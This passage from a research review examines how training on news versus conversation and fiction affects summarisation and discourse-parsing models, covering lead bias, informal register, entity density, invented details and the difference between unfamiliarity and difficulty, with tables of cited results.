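*Register Always Matters* says its result for news contrasts with this one, but the two experiments tested different things. The English model learned only from news, while the Norwegian model already had a broad base of training text. News could easily be a poor sole source of training text but a useful addition to other sources. The texts also differed, since the Norwegian newspapers came from publishers and the library, while the English news was web pages that a program had labelled as news.

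Some of the Norwegian gain may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison is with the base model before that training, not with a copy given the same amount of extra training on more base text. This makes the fiction result more striking, since the model became slightly worse despite the extra training. Fiction was also the smallest collection in the table, so the model must have gone through it more times than the others, and the repetition may have made it less useful.

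Few of the tasks were likely to reveal the benefits of fiction, and none was designed to measure whether a model could follow a plot. The fiction-trained model did produce the most varied writing, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language. Their results suggest that fiction is poor preparation for a general set of Norwegian language tasks, but do not show whether a model trained on more novels would be better at summarising a story.

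The effect of the copyrighted text also depended on what the model had already learned. De la Rosa and colleagues repeated the main comparison with models that started from Mistral 7B, which was trained mainly on English. Adding the whole copyrighted collection then made very little difference. Mistral may already have been trained on so much text that more helped little, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar material. Fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 instructions also narrowed the gap between models trained with and without the copyrighted text. If the same holds for larger models, a modest change in the share of news or fiction would matter less for them than for the small models in most of these experiments.

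### Does the effect change during training?

Nishida and colleagues looked for changes in the influence of different texts over the course of pretraining. They analysed 18 training runs of open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Their measure of influence is how far a training update moves the model towards its final state:

contribution = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

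Here θₜ is all the model's parameters before the update, θₜ₊₁ is the parameters after it, and θ* is the parameters at the end of training. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of parameters. If the squared distance to the final parameters falls from 100 to 98, the update's contribution is 2. A negative contribution means the update moved the model further from its final parameters. Each update uses many texts, so the researchers used saved copies of the model from different points in training to estimate how much each text contributed.

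Texts about books and literature were relatively more influential early in training, and texts about science and computing became more influential later. This broadly supports adding mathematics and code towards the end of training. But the labels describe subject matter, not genre, so a novel and a newspaper review of it could both count as "books and literature". Influence here also means moving the model towards its final parameters, which is different from making it better at a particular task.

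When Nishida and colleagues measured influence by how well the models predicted new text on a given subject, they did not consistently find the same shift from literature to science. Early in training, the most helpful texts came disproportionately from the subject being tested, especially for science. Later, they came from a wider range of subjects. If genre works the same way, a model would depend on conversation to learn about conversation mainly at the start of training, and could learn more from other kinds of text afterwards.

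## Which habits learned from news fail on conversation and fiction?

The PEGASUS experiments suggest that BRIO's trouble with conversation came mainly from its final training on BBC summaries. The most damaging habit it learned there was probably adding background details missing from the text. Lead bias, a more familiar explanation, accounts for CTRLSum's trouble better than BRIO's, and recent large models show little of it. Informal language also seems to matter, but the number of people, places and things in a text explains very little.

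### Copying the opening

Copying the opening as a summary works fairly well for a news report, which puts its main point first, but it would fail on the invented library conversation, because the first line, "You went down there?", doesn't give the main point.

Grusky and colleagues tested a program that copied the first three sentences of each news article as its summary. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 38.6 on CNN/DailyMail and 30.5 on Newsroom, while the best trained systems in their comparison scored 34.3 and 26.0. Human raters also gave the copied openings the highest marks. But the program's score depends on how the publisher writes summaries. It scored 53.1 on the third of Newsroom whose summaries borrow most from the article, and 13.7 on the third that borrow least. Trained systems have since overtaken it, and by 2020 the large PEGASUS model scored about 44 on CNN/DailyMail and 45 on Newsroom.

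A model trained on such articles can learn to choose sentences by their position and make little use of their content. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained programs to pick whole sentences from several kinds of text, separately for each kind. The table gives the percentage of word pairs in the human summaries that also occur in the chosen sentences (ROUGE-2 recall). The last column gives the score for a program that used the human summary to choose sentences, which is roughly the best score any selection could reach.

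| Kind of text | Opening of the text | Best trained program | Near-ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 |
| News (Document Understanding Conferences) | 21.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 |
| Personal stories on Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 |

On both news collections, the best trained program scored less than 2 points higher than copying the opening, but on meetings it scored three times as high as copying. The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because the second news collection was also small, with 516 training articles compared with 404 stories and 98 meetings. Kedzie and colleagues conclude that sentence position dominates what models learn from news, but not what they learn from other texts. Jung, Kang and Mentch (2019), in *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, examined nine datasets and also found a strong effect of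 position in news but not in meeting minutes or academic papers.

Lead bias should do less damage on short personal stories than on conversation. Copying the opening of a story reached two-thirds of the near-ideal score, the same proportion as on CNN/DailyMail, while copying the opening of a meeting reached less than a quarter. The evidence is thin, because there were only 48 test stories, and some may have been so short that the opening covered much of the plot.

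News-trained systems differ in how much lead bias they show. *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) compares two programs on CNN/DailyMail. The older one mostly took the first three sentences and almost never chose any from the seventh to the thirteenth. The newer one, which weighs each sentence against those it has already chosen, took more than 30% of its sentences from the fourth to the sixth.

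PEGASUS learns by regenerating sentences removed from a document. To test how opening sentences affect this pretraining, Zhang and colleagues pretrained small versions of the model on web pages, each with a different rule for which sentences to remove, and then fine-tuned them on each dataset. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Sentences removed | XSum (news) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | WikiHow (instructions) | Reddit (personal stories) |
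|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences | 39.2 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| Random sentences | 39.3 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 24.0 |
| Sentences sharing most words with the rest | 39.8 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 24.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that training on opening sentences worked decently for news but significantly worse for instructions and stories. The differences are small, at most 1.3 points, but they might have been larger without fine-tuning, which could have weakened the habit in every version. The result for XSum, a news dataset, falls between those for the other news dataset and the Reddit stories, perhaps because XSum's articles are missing their introductory sentences.

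That removal also makes it hard to attribute BRIO's failures to lead bias. Narayan and colleagues found that the first remaining sentence of an XSum article scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1, and the best single sentence only 29.8. Copying the opening would therefore have been a poor strategy in BRIO's final training. CTRLSum, which learned from CNN/DailyMail, is a much better example of lead bias. On one how-to guide it returned only the title, "How to Grow Beavertail Cactus." Every entity it mentioned on the two test guides was salient, but it mentioned only 6% of the salient ones.

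### Lead bias in newer models

GPT-4 did not copy openings in Lin and Zeldes's tests, and later studies suggest that lead bias is usually weak in large models. Lead bias is one form of position bias, a tendency to use information differently depending on where it appears in the input.

*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) reports tests on collections of social media posts. BART's summaries shared up to three times as many words with the beginning of the input, while PEGASUS and GPT-3.5 showed only a weak bias. This fits the Georgetown results, since CTRLSum was built from BART and BRIO from PEGASUS. But BART showed a strong bias only when the researchers grouped posts written in similar language, so the habit depended on how the posts were arranged.

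Lead bias may also depend on the length of the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had a fairly mild lead bias but some other models had a strong one, especially in very short summaries. Lin and Zeldes asked for a single sentence, the kind of summary most likely to show this bias.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries by several language models matched each part of the source. On interviews and product reviews, average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning, and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and the end. Only 4% to 8% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by at least 5%. Some of the extra similarity to the beginning may be justified, because interviews often begin by introducing the guest and the subject.

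Two studies changed the order of the input. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised sets of news articles with different political leanings. Changing which article came first usually changed the ROUGE-1 score by less than 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents and a question that only one of the documents could answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but by 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning models were almost unaffected.

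Some models favour the start of the input and others the end, and this bias changes with the task and the length of the text, according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). Most of the models Hicke and colleagues tested on novels gave extra space to the ending, which a habit learned from news reports would not produce.

These results suggest that lead bias is probably not the main cause of current models' errors on conversation. They don't rule it out, because the two studies from 2026 moved whole documents around, and a model that can find an answer in the tenth document may still miss a decision made in the tenth minute of a phone call. A more direct test would use conversations that differ only in when the speakers reach their decision.

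### Informal language

Biber describes registers using dimensions, which are groups of linguistic features that tend to occur together. The best known dimension runs from involved to informational language. Involved language suits people who are interacting and have little time to plan. It has many first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, questions, and verbs such as "think" and "know". Informational language packs facts into nouns, adjectives and prepositional phrases. Conversation is close to the involved end and news reporting to the informational end. Fiction usually falls between them because it mixes dialogue with narration.

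An invented exchange shows why involved language is hard to summarise. There are two speakers, and a slash marks each change:

*So I rang him and he goes, you said you'd – / Mm. / – sort the deposit. And I never said that. / No. / She did. / So is she paying it? / Well, she's just bought a car.*

The "you" in the first line refers to the speaker, because she is repeating what a man said to her. "Mm" is a back-channel, a sound that shows someone is listening. A system that treats it as agreement will report that the listener also thinks the speaker made the promise. "No" looks like a denial but supports her. "She did" means that another woman promised to sort out the deposit, but the promise is in an unfinished sentence two turns earlier. None of the four people is named, so a reader of the transcript doesn't know who they are, though the speakers do.

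Real transcripts have the same features. In one of the Georgetown conversations, Miles asks whether he has already told his friends about "that woman, who uh, went after that guy there". "There" refers to Bahia, which his friend Jamie had mentioned earlier, and Miles names neither the woman nor the man. News reporters avoid such references because readers couldn't follow them, so a model trained mainly on news summaries gets little practice at resolving them.

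The Georgetown scores suggest that informal language is more of a problem than speech itself. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for four spoken genres and one written genre.

| System | Interviews | Speeches | Vlogs | Conversation | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.5 | 27.3 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| CTRLSum | 35.0 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 38.0 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 28.8 |

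All three systems did better on interviews and speeches than on vlogs and conversation. The interviews are with politicians and come from the news site Wikinews, and Lin and Zeldes note that their language resembles news. BRIO and CTRLSum scored higher on the interviews than on the news stories.

Textbooks don't fit this explanation. Their language is informational, yet BRIO did as badly on them as on conversation. Reddit discussions don't fit either, since they are informal but GPT-4 got its best entity score on them. Register therefore explains the order of the spoken genres much better than it explains the results as a whole.

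When Kedzie and colleagues removed function words, such as "the" and "of", from meeting transcripts, their sentence-picking program's score rose from 5.5 to 6.3. On CNN/DailyMail, the same change lowered the score slightly, from 25.4 to 25.2. Some function words in speech may make it harder for a simple program to pick sentences. This may not apply to newer models, because the program averaged the words in each sentence and ignored their order, which newer models don't do.

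### Fewer entities, mentioned more often

News reports introduce many people, places and things, and often name them in full. A model trained on news could learn to find a text's topic from its names, and would then lose an important clue in conversation. Lin and Zeldes's counts allow a rough test of this. For selected genres, the table shows the entity density, the average number of times a text mentions each entity, and two of the scores.

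| Genre | Distinct entities per 100 tokens | Mentions per entity | BRIO, entity F1 | GPT-4, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 18.3 | 1.7 | .522 | 46.2 |
| Travel guides | 17.9 | 1.5 | .099 | 29.3 |
| Textbooks | 17.3 | 1.6 | .166 | 28.8 |
| News | 15.8 | 1.9 | .400 | 46.7 |
| Fiction | 13.4 | 2.1 | .160 | 29.7 |
| Vlogs | 9.7 | 2.8 | .379 | 25.3 |
| Conversation | 8.2 | 3.0 | .284 | 18.8 |

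Conversation has about half as many distinct entities as news in the same amount of text, but almost as many mentions of entities (25 per 100 tokens, compared with 29 in news). Speakers keep referring to the same few people and things, often with a pronoun. Fiction is much closer to news on both measures.

A rank correlation shows how far two measures put the genres in the same order. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across all twelve genres, density has these correlations with the scores:

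| System | Entity F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

With only twelve genres, a correlation needs to be about 0.59 to be statistically significant, and none of these is that high. The higher correlations for ROUGE-1 also depend heavily on conversation and vlogs. Without those two genres, the correlation falls from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4 and from 0.50 to 0.36 for BRIO. Both genres have few entities, but they are also the most informal speech in the collection, so the correlations may reflect register rather than entity density.

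Travel guides are the clearest counterexample. They have more distinct entities per 100 tokens than news, yet BRIO's entity score is lower on them than on any other genre. Most of the names in a long list of beaches, hotels and bus routes don't belong in a one-sentence summary.

Lin and Zeldes suggest almost the opposite problem for academic writing and speeches. Those documents contain about 170 entities each, and only 3% to 6% are salient, so the salient ones may be hard to pick out. But textbooks have even more entities per document (192), and GPT-4's entity score on them was slightly above its average. Only 4% of the entities in the Reddit discussions are salient, and GPT-4 got its highest score on those.

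These counts don't show whether names in particular help, because they include unnamed entities such as "the stairs" or "my back". Kedzie and colleagues came closer to testing this when they removed every noun from the text. Their program's score fell by only 0.1 points on CNN/DailyMail articles, from 25.4 to 25.3, but by almost a third on meetings, from 5.5 to 3.8. Evidently a program trained on news can do without names and other nouns as long as it has each sentence's position. If it learns to neglect them, it will be badly prepared for meetings, where they matter more.

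Newer models don't seem to overuse names. In Hicke and colleagues' study of novels, the Wikipedia summaries had 8.9 named entities per 100 words, and the nine models averaged between 6.8 and 8.5.

### Added details and stock openings

A model fine-tuned on summaries learns what a summary should look like and how to choose its content. BRIO learned both from the BBC introductions in XSum, which can contain facts missing from the rest of the article.

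*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens. Three annotators checked the BBC introductions to 500 articles and summaries by four systems trained on XSum. They distinguished added material, which the article doesn't contain, from distorted material, which misuses something in the article. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported.

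| Summary by | Added material | Distorted material | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists | 73.1 | 7.4 | 76.9 |
| BERTS2S, a pretrained system | 64.1 | 16.9 | 73.1 |
| Three systems without pretraining | 63.3–71.5 | 17.7–19.9 | 75.3–79.3 |

More than three-quarters of the reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support. That is higher than the share Dahan and Stanovsky cite, about half, perhaps because a summary counted here if even one word was unsupported.

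The systems added material about as often as the journalists did, but over 90% of the systems' additions were false. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, since reporters know more about a story than they put in the article. The systems had learned to add details without having that background information or any other reliable way to get the details right.

One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the vote to be his party's candidate for mayor of London. The reference summary gives the election year, 2016, which the article never mentions. One system's summary also included the correct year, but called him "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking to stand for Labour, the rival party. Another system's summary stated that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor. The article mentions UKIP, a smaller party, only because Zac Goldsmith hoped to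 attract some of its supporters.

The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith still had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7. BRIO's special training ranks candidate summaries by ROUGE, so it can favour a false summary that shares enough words with the reference, and it has no specific penalty for invented names.

The text of a news article limits which details are plausible in a summary. With fiction, BRIO had no real event to report, and it turned the Frankfurt story into arts news. Its stock opening about journalists in a summary of a conversation was probably also a learned habit, since it disappeared after fine-tuning. Learned habits also explain the results on travel guides, textbooks and how-to guides, which the other explanations account for less well. These texts are written and factual, but a BBC introduction is the wrong kind of summary for them.

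Training on news doesn't always produce this habit. CTRLSum learned from the bullet-point summaries in CNN/DailyMail, which take most of their words from the article, and it copied sentences and invented hardly anything. The two systems failed in nearly opposite ways because they had learned from different kinds of news summary.

Flawed reference summaries don't account for every error, either, because the four XSum systems distorted material more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute the distortions to a poor grasp of the document as a whole. Pretraining helped a little, since BERTS2S produced the most faithful summaries of the four.

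GPT-4 also adds details, though far less extreme ones. In its summary of one conversation, it mentioned a speaker's "long" friendship, though nothing in the text shows how long the two had known each other. Lin and Zeldes found its summaries of fiction too specific, with details such as the hero's panic and the city's security measures. Neither fault is likely to come from BBC-style introductions.

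### Unstated meaning

In the exchange about the deposit, one speaker asks whether the woman is paying, and another answers that she has just bought a car. The reply probably means that she can't afford to pay, but the speaker doesn't say so. Similarly, when Miles says of the dance class, "I would have gone today, if it wasn't for my back," a listener understands that he stayed away and that his back hurts. Readers of fiction also have to infer what isn't stated, and the models that Subbiah and colleagues tested sometimes missed what a story implied.

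A news report usually has a sentence that states its main point. A model can therefore learn to summarise news by finding that sentence and shortening it, without much practice at inferring a point that is left unstated.

Kedzie and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence. A program made near-ideal sentence selections with the human summary in view, but they contained only 8.7% of the summary's word pairs for meetings and 16.2% for personal stories, compared with 36.2% for CNN/DailyMail. Better sentence selection could not have produced a meeting summary that closely resembled the human one. Part of the difference comes from rewording, because people writing up a meeting replace "yeah, let's do that" with "the team agreed". The scores don't distinguish such rewording from conclusions that the speakers left unstated.

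News can be just as hard to summarise by selecting text from the source. The best single sentence in an XSum article has a ROUGE-2 score of only 8.8. That score also penalises extra words, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.7% for meetings, but it shows that a news summary may share little wording with the article. Maynez and colleagues also point out that a journalist may write "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. BRIO's training examples therefore required some inference, but they also included details that no reader could have inferred from the text, so a model trained on them has no clear signal for telling a sound conclusion from a guess.

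Unstated meaning can't be the main reason for BRIO's failures outside news. How-to guides give explicit instructions, yet BRIO's ROUGE-1 score on them was 15.6, less than a point above its score on conversation.

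## Are conversation and fiction unfamiliar to models, or simply harder?

A model may do badly on conversation because it has had little training on it, or because conversation is hard even for a model trained on it. More transcripts would help in the first case but might do little in the second. The evidence differs between tasks. A summariser trained on short chats summarises them far better than one trained on news, so unfamiliarity matters a great deal for that task. But a program that analyses the structure of a text improved only slightly on real conversations when its training included some. Lack of training also explains only a small part of that program's difficulty with fiction. The leading summarisers of early 2026 trailed human writers by about as much on novels as on news.

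### How to tell unfamiliarity from difficulty

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model trained on news scores 90 on news and 75 on conversation. An identical model trained on conversation scores 80 on conversation. The first model's fall of 15 points then has two parts:

90 − 75 = (80 − 75) + (90 − 80)

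The first bracket, 5 points, is the loss from unfamiliarity, because training on conversation would recover it. The second, 10 points, is the loss from conversation being harder, which remains even after that training. If the model trained on conversation scored only 70, the news-trained model would outperform it, and unfamiliarity could not explain any of the fall.

A genre's difficulty in this sense depends on the model and on how much training data it had. If a model scores badly on a genre and people do too, the texts may be ambiguous or the scoring unfair. But if people do well, as they did on conversation in GUMSum, a better model could presumably do well too.

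Calderon and colleagues made over 14,000 comparisons of this kind across seven tasks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its texts included fiction and telephone conversations. A large version of RoBERTa scored 89.3 on average on the kind of text it had trained on and 87.8 on the others. Each kind was used for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out in these averages, and the remaining 1.5-point gap measures the effect of unfamiliarity. In the worst pairing, training on a different kind of text lowered the score by only 2.9 points.

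Performance fell much more on another task, in which RoBERTa had to find the features that reviewers mentioned and judge what they thought of each one. Its average score dropped from 73.3 to 49.4 on unfamiliar kinds of review. The effect of unfamiliarity therefore depends on the task as well as the text. Calderon and colleagues also found that a large fall in score often reflected a move to a harder kind of text, so a fall alone is weak evidence that a model generalises badly.

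### A parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal*

A discourse parser splits a text into roughly clause-length units and groups them into a tree, marking which units are more important and how they relate, for example as cause and effect. The tree helps with summarising because it identifies the text's most central unit.

Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, trained one parser on *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989 and another on an earlier version of the Georgetown documents, which covers the same twelve genres as GUMSum. The two collections are about the same size. The table gives span scores out of 100, which measure how well a parser's groupings match those of human annotators.

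| Training texts | *Journal* articles | Georgetown, all genres | Georgetown news |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 76.5 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| Georgetown, all genres | 72.7 | 69.9 | 71.6 |

The *Journal*-trained parser scored 11.2 points lower on the Georgetown documents than on *Journal* articles. Training on Georgetown documents recovered 4.6 of those points. The other 6.6 points count as difficulty, at least for a parser that has to learn twelve genres from 145 documents.

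The *Journal*-trained parser also lost 5.5 points on Georgetown's news stories, so even a change of news source can lower a parser's score. Training on Georgetown data recovered only 0.6 of these points. But when Liu and Zeldes repeated the experiment with a parser of a different design, training on Georgetown data raised the score on the same stories from 67.9 to 73.4. The test set contained only about two news stories, so neither result is reliable enough to show how much of the loss was due to unfamiliarity.

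Training mattered much more for finding the central unit, which is closer to what a summariser has to do. The *Journal*-trained parser found it in one of the 24 Georgetown test documents, and the Georgetown-trained parser found it in nine. On *Journal* articles, a parser trained on both collections found it 84% of the time. A parser can evidently group clauses fairly well in an unfamiliar genre and still miss the central unit, and suitable training only partly corrects this.

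### Leaving out one genre at a time

The Georgetown documents all follow the same annotation rules, which allows a cleaner comparison. Liu and Zeldes trained the parser with and without particular genres and tested both versions on the same four documents from each genre. These are some of the span scores, with the losses calculated before rounding:

| Genre tested | Genre included in training | Genre left out | Loss |
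|---|---|---|---|
| News | 71.7 | 72.2 | −0.5 |
| How-to guides | 76.5 | 67.1 | 9.3 |
| Fiction | 66.3 | 64.5 | 1.8 |
| Vlogs | 64.8 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Conversation | 45.4 | 42.7 | 2.7 |

The parser scored 71.7 on news but 42.7 on conversation when it was trained without any conversation. Including conversation in the training data raised the conversation score by 2.7 points, so about nine-tenths of the 29-point gap was not due to the lack of conversation in training. When fiction was left out of training, the parser scored 7.2 points lower on fiction than on news, and including it recovered 1.8 of those points.

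How-to guides are an example of unfamiliar text. When the parser's training data included no guides, it did worse on guides than on news. With just 15 in the training data, it did better on guides than on news. Part of the reason is that some words work differently in instructions. In news, "until" usually signals time, but in advice such as "Don't use a joke until you're completely comfortable with it", it introduces a condition. A parser can learn a convention like this from a few guides, so adding more of them to the training data is a good remedy.

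Leaving out news did no harm, perhaps because the training data still included similar text, such as interviews with politicians. Liu and Zeldes suggest that collecting more news may not be a priority.

The result for conversation has several weaknesses. The collection had only nine conversations, and four of them were test documents, so the parser that included conversation trained on only five. Five may be too few to make a genre familiar, so the comparison may understate what training could do. But the version without conversation also lacked speeches, textbooks and vlogs, and had 22% fewer units to learn from, so some of the 2.7 points may come from having less data of any kind. Both versions started from the same pretrained language model, so the experiment did not test the effect of seeing more conversation in pretraining.

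The five conversations did not solve the problem, but hundreds might help much more. Liu and Zeldes attribute the low scores to features that the other genres lack, including back-channels, false starts and abrupt changes of topic.

Human scores could show how much room parsers have to improve, but the study has none for conversation. For *Journal* articles, it cites a human score of 78.7, about 2 points above the parser's. *GENTLE* (2023), which introduced a test set of unusual genres, reports that human annotators were generally more accurate than the programs but found some genres particularly difficult. If people disagree about the structure of a rambling conversation, no parser could match the annotations perfectly, and part of the remaining 26 points would reflect that disagreement.

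### Discourse parsing in 2026

Some of the difficulty that Liu and Zeldes measured has since disappeared. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, trained newer parsers on the *Journal* and on a version of the Georgetown collection that had grown to 16 genres and 211 training documents. One of them had a span score of 78.0 on *Journal* articles and 76.4 on Georgetown documents, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with 6.6 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the genres changed, but it suggests that better models, more data or both can reduce the apparent difficulty. Almost every system still linked units more accurately in writing than in speech.

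Gessler and Zeldes also gave large general-purpose models worked examples and asked them to produce the trees without further training. The better of the two Qwen 3.5 models scored 60.9 on the *Journal* and 56.4 on the Georgetown documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored even lower, partly because it failed to produce a valid tree for 15 of the 32 Georgetown documents, each of which was scored as zero. These models were far behind the trained parsers even on news, so their main problem was the task itself rather than the genre. Gessler and Zeldes think that more annotated data may bring the greatest gains, especially in languages that have little.

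### Three training genres or six

A developer who doesn't know which genres a system will be used on can't collect data for each one, but training on a wider variety might help. Liu and Zeldes tested this by training the parser on three sets of Georgetown documents, nearly equal in size and each containing about a quarter of the collection's units. They then tested it on six other genres. In the table, the relation score also requires the parser to label correctly how the units relate.

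| Training genres | Average span score, six unseen genres | Average relation score, six unseen genres | Span score, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing, biography, news | 62.6 | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| Fiction, interviews, how-to guides | 63.8 | 38.4 | 40.3 |
| All six | 63.5 | 40.0 | 37.9 |

Training on the six-genre set raised scores by about one point across the three measures Liu and Zeldes used, compared with the average of the two narrower sets. Most of this came from the relation labels, while the gain in span score was only 0.3 and not statistically significant. They conclude that developers should add new genres before more text in the existing ones. The benefit is small, although it might be larger with more data.

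For parsing conversation, which genres the parser was trained on mattered more than how many. The parser trained on fiction, interviews and how-to guides scored 5.5 points higher on conversation than the one trained on academic writing, biography and news, and 2.4 points higher than the one trained on all six. Interviews, like conversation, consist of people speaking in turn, and fiction often contains dialogue. A developer who expects to process conversation but has no transcripts would probably do better to collect text that resembles conversation than to add more genres.

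### Genre, style and topic in summarisation

For summarisation itself, *DomainSum* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compares three sizes of shift: from news to another kind of text (genre), from one news publisher to another (style), and from one subject to another within CNN's news (topic). Yuan and Zhang trained copies of BART on 10,000 examples of one kind of text and tested them on others. The table compares each copy with one trained on the kind of text being tested. Scores combine ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the style and topic rows show the largest loss for each type of shift.

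| Shift | Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score with matching training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | News | Messenger chats | 21.7 | 37.6 | 15.9 |
| Genre | News | Reddit stories | 12.3 | 20.9 | 8.5 |
| Genre | News | How-to guides | 16.4 | 24.7 | 8.3 |
| Genre | News | Medical papers | 19.4 | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Style | CNN | *New York Daily News* | 47.5 | 53.8 | 6.3 |
| Topic | Soccer | Crime | 29.8 | 31.5 | 1.7 |

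Yuan and Zhang conclude that genre shifts are the hardest for models and topic shifts the easiest. This is true overall, but a change of genre doesn't always matter more than a change of publisher. The news-trained model lost less performance on medical papers than the CNN-trained model did on another newspaper.

The result for chats is the reverse of the one for discourse parsing. The news-trained BART scored 28.4 on news and 21.7 on chats, a fall of almost 7 points. But when trained on the genre it was tested on, BART scored 9 points higher on chats than on news. By Calderon and colleagues' calculation, chats were the easier genre, and unfamiliarity accounts for more than the whole fall.

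One reason for the contrast is that SAMSum's made-up chats are much simpler than real conversation. They average 127 tokens, while the real conversations in the parsing study average over 1,100. Training on such chats may therefore help less with summarizing an hour-long meeting.

The loss may also exaggerate how badly the news-trained model understood the chats. The reference summaries average 58 tokens for news and 23 for chats. If a model writes 58 tokens about a chat, as its training rewarded, well over half of its words can't match the reference, even if every statement is true. Training on chats corrects the length as well as any misunderstanding.

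Yuan and Zhang's tests of prompted models suggest that such conventions matter. With no worked examples, GPT-4o mini scored almost the same on news (24.8) and chats (25.0). Adding two examples to the prompt raised its score on chats by 4.8 points but left its news score unchanged. Two examples can show a model how long a summary should be and how to phrase it, but they can hardly teach it to follow a conversation. If a model understands the text but writes the wrong kind of summary, examples or clearer instructions are a much easier fix than new training data.

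The study also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which Yuan and Zhang think may generalise better than BART. On chats, it scored only 1.6 points lower when fine-tuned on news than when fine-tuned on chats. But fine-tuning on chats had evidently made the model worse at summarising them, since it scored 26.1 without fine-tuning and 17.7 after it. The small gap is not good evidence that the model generalises well, because the score it is measured against was already low.

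Yuan and Zhang did not include fiction or a human baseline. The Reddit stories are the nearest substitute for fiction, and training on matching data raised BART's score on them from 12.3 to 20.9. This gain suggests a large effect of unfamiliarity, though some of it may again come from learning the format, since the summaries average only 28 tokens. That would fit the PEGASUS experiments, in which the choice of pretraining text hardly mattered for such stories.

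### Human writers and models on novels and news

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The texts were Chinese web novels, English news, scientific papers, conference talks and European Union laws. Crowd workers saw each text with one human summary and five model summaries, in random order and without labels. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six.

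Human summaries ranked above model summaries in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. People scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, as the models were more likely to leave out important content or misstate it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than people on coherence.

If fiction posed a special problem for models, the human lead should be larger on novels than on news. The table shows the human score minus the average of the five models. The first four rows use the 5-point scale, and the last uses a 0-to-1 scale from automatic checks of how many of a summary's claims the source supports.

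| Measure | Novels | News |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, published human summaries | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Faithfulness, published human summaries | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Informativeness, newly written human summaries | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Faithfulness, newly written human summaries | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Claims supported by the source | 0.063 | 0.065 |

The leads are almost identical, so these models show no special weakness on fiction. People's largest lead in informativeness was on European Union laws, at 0.45 with the published summaries. More novels in the training data might still improve the models' summaries, but these results don't suggest that novels are where the models need the most improvement.

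However, the news and novel tasks were not closely matched. Each news summary had to combine several articles about one event, including points on which they disagreed, which is harder than summarising a single report. If the human lead is smaller on single reports, comparing novels with those would make fiction look like more of a problem for models. The novels were also in Chinese and the news in English, and the ratings in the table cover only 24 texts of each kind. The writers of the new summaries had only two hours per text, though some of the novels may run to more than 100,000 characters. None of the texts were conversations, so the study doesn't show whether people have a larger lead there.

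Length may matter more than genre. When Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest, and the lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. This variation within one genre is far larger than the difference between novels and news. A model that has trouble combining information from distant parts of a long text would benefit more from better methods for handling length than from more examples of a particular genre.

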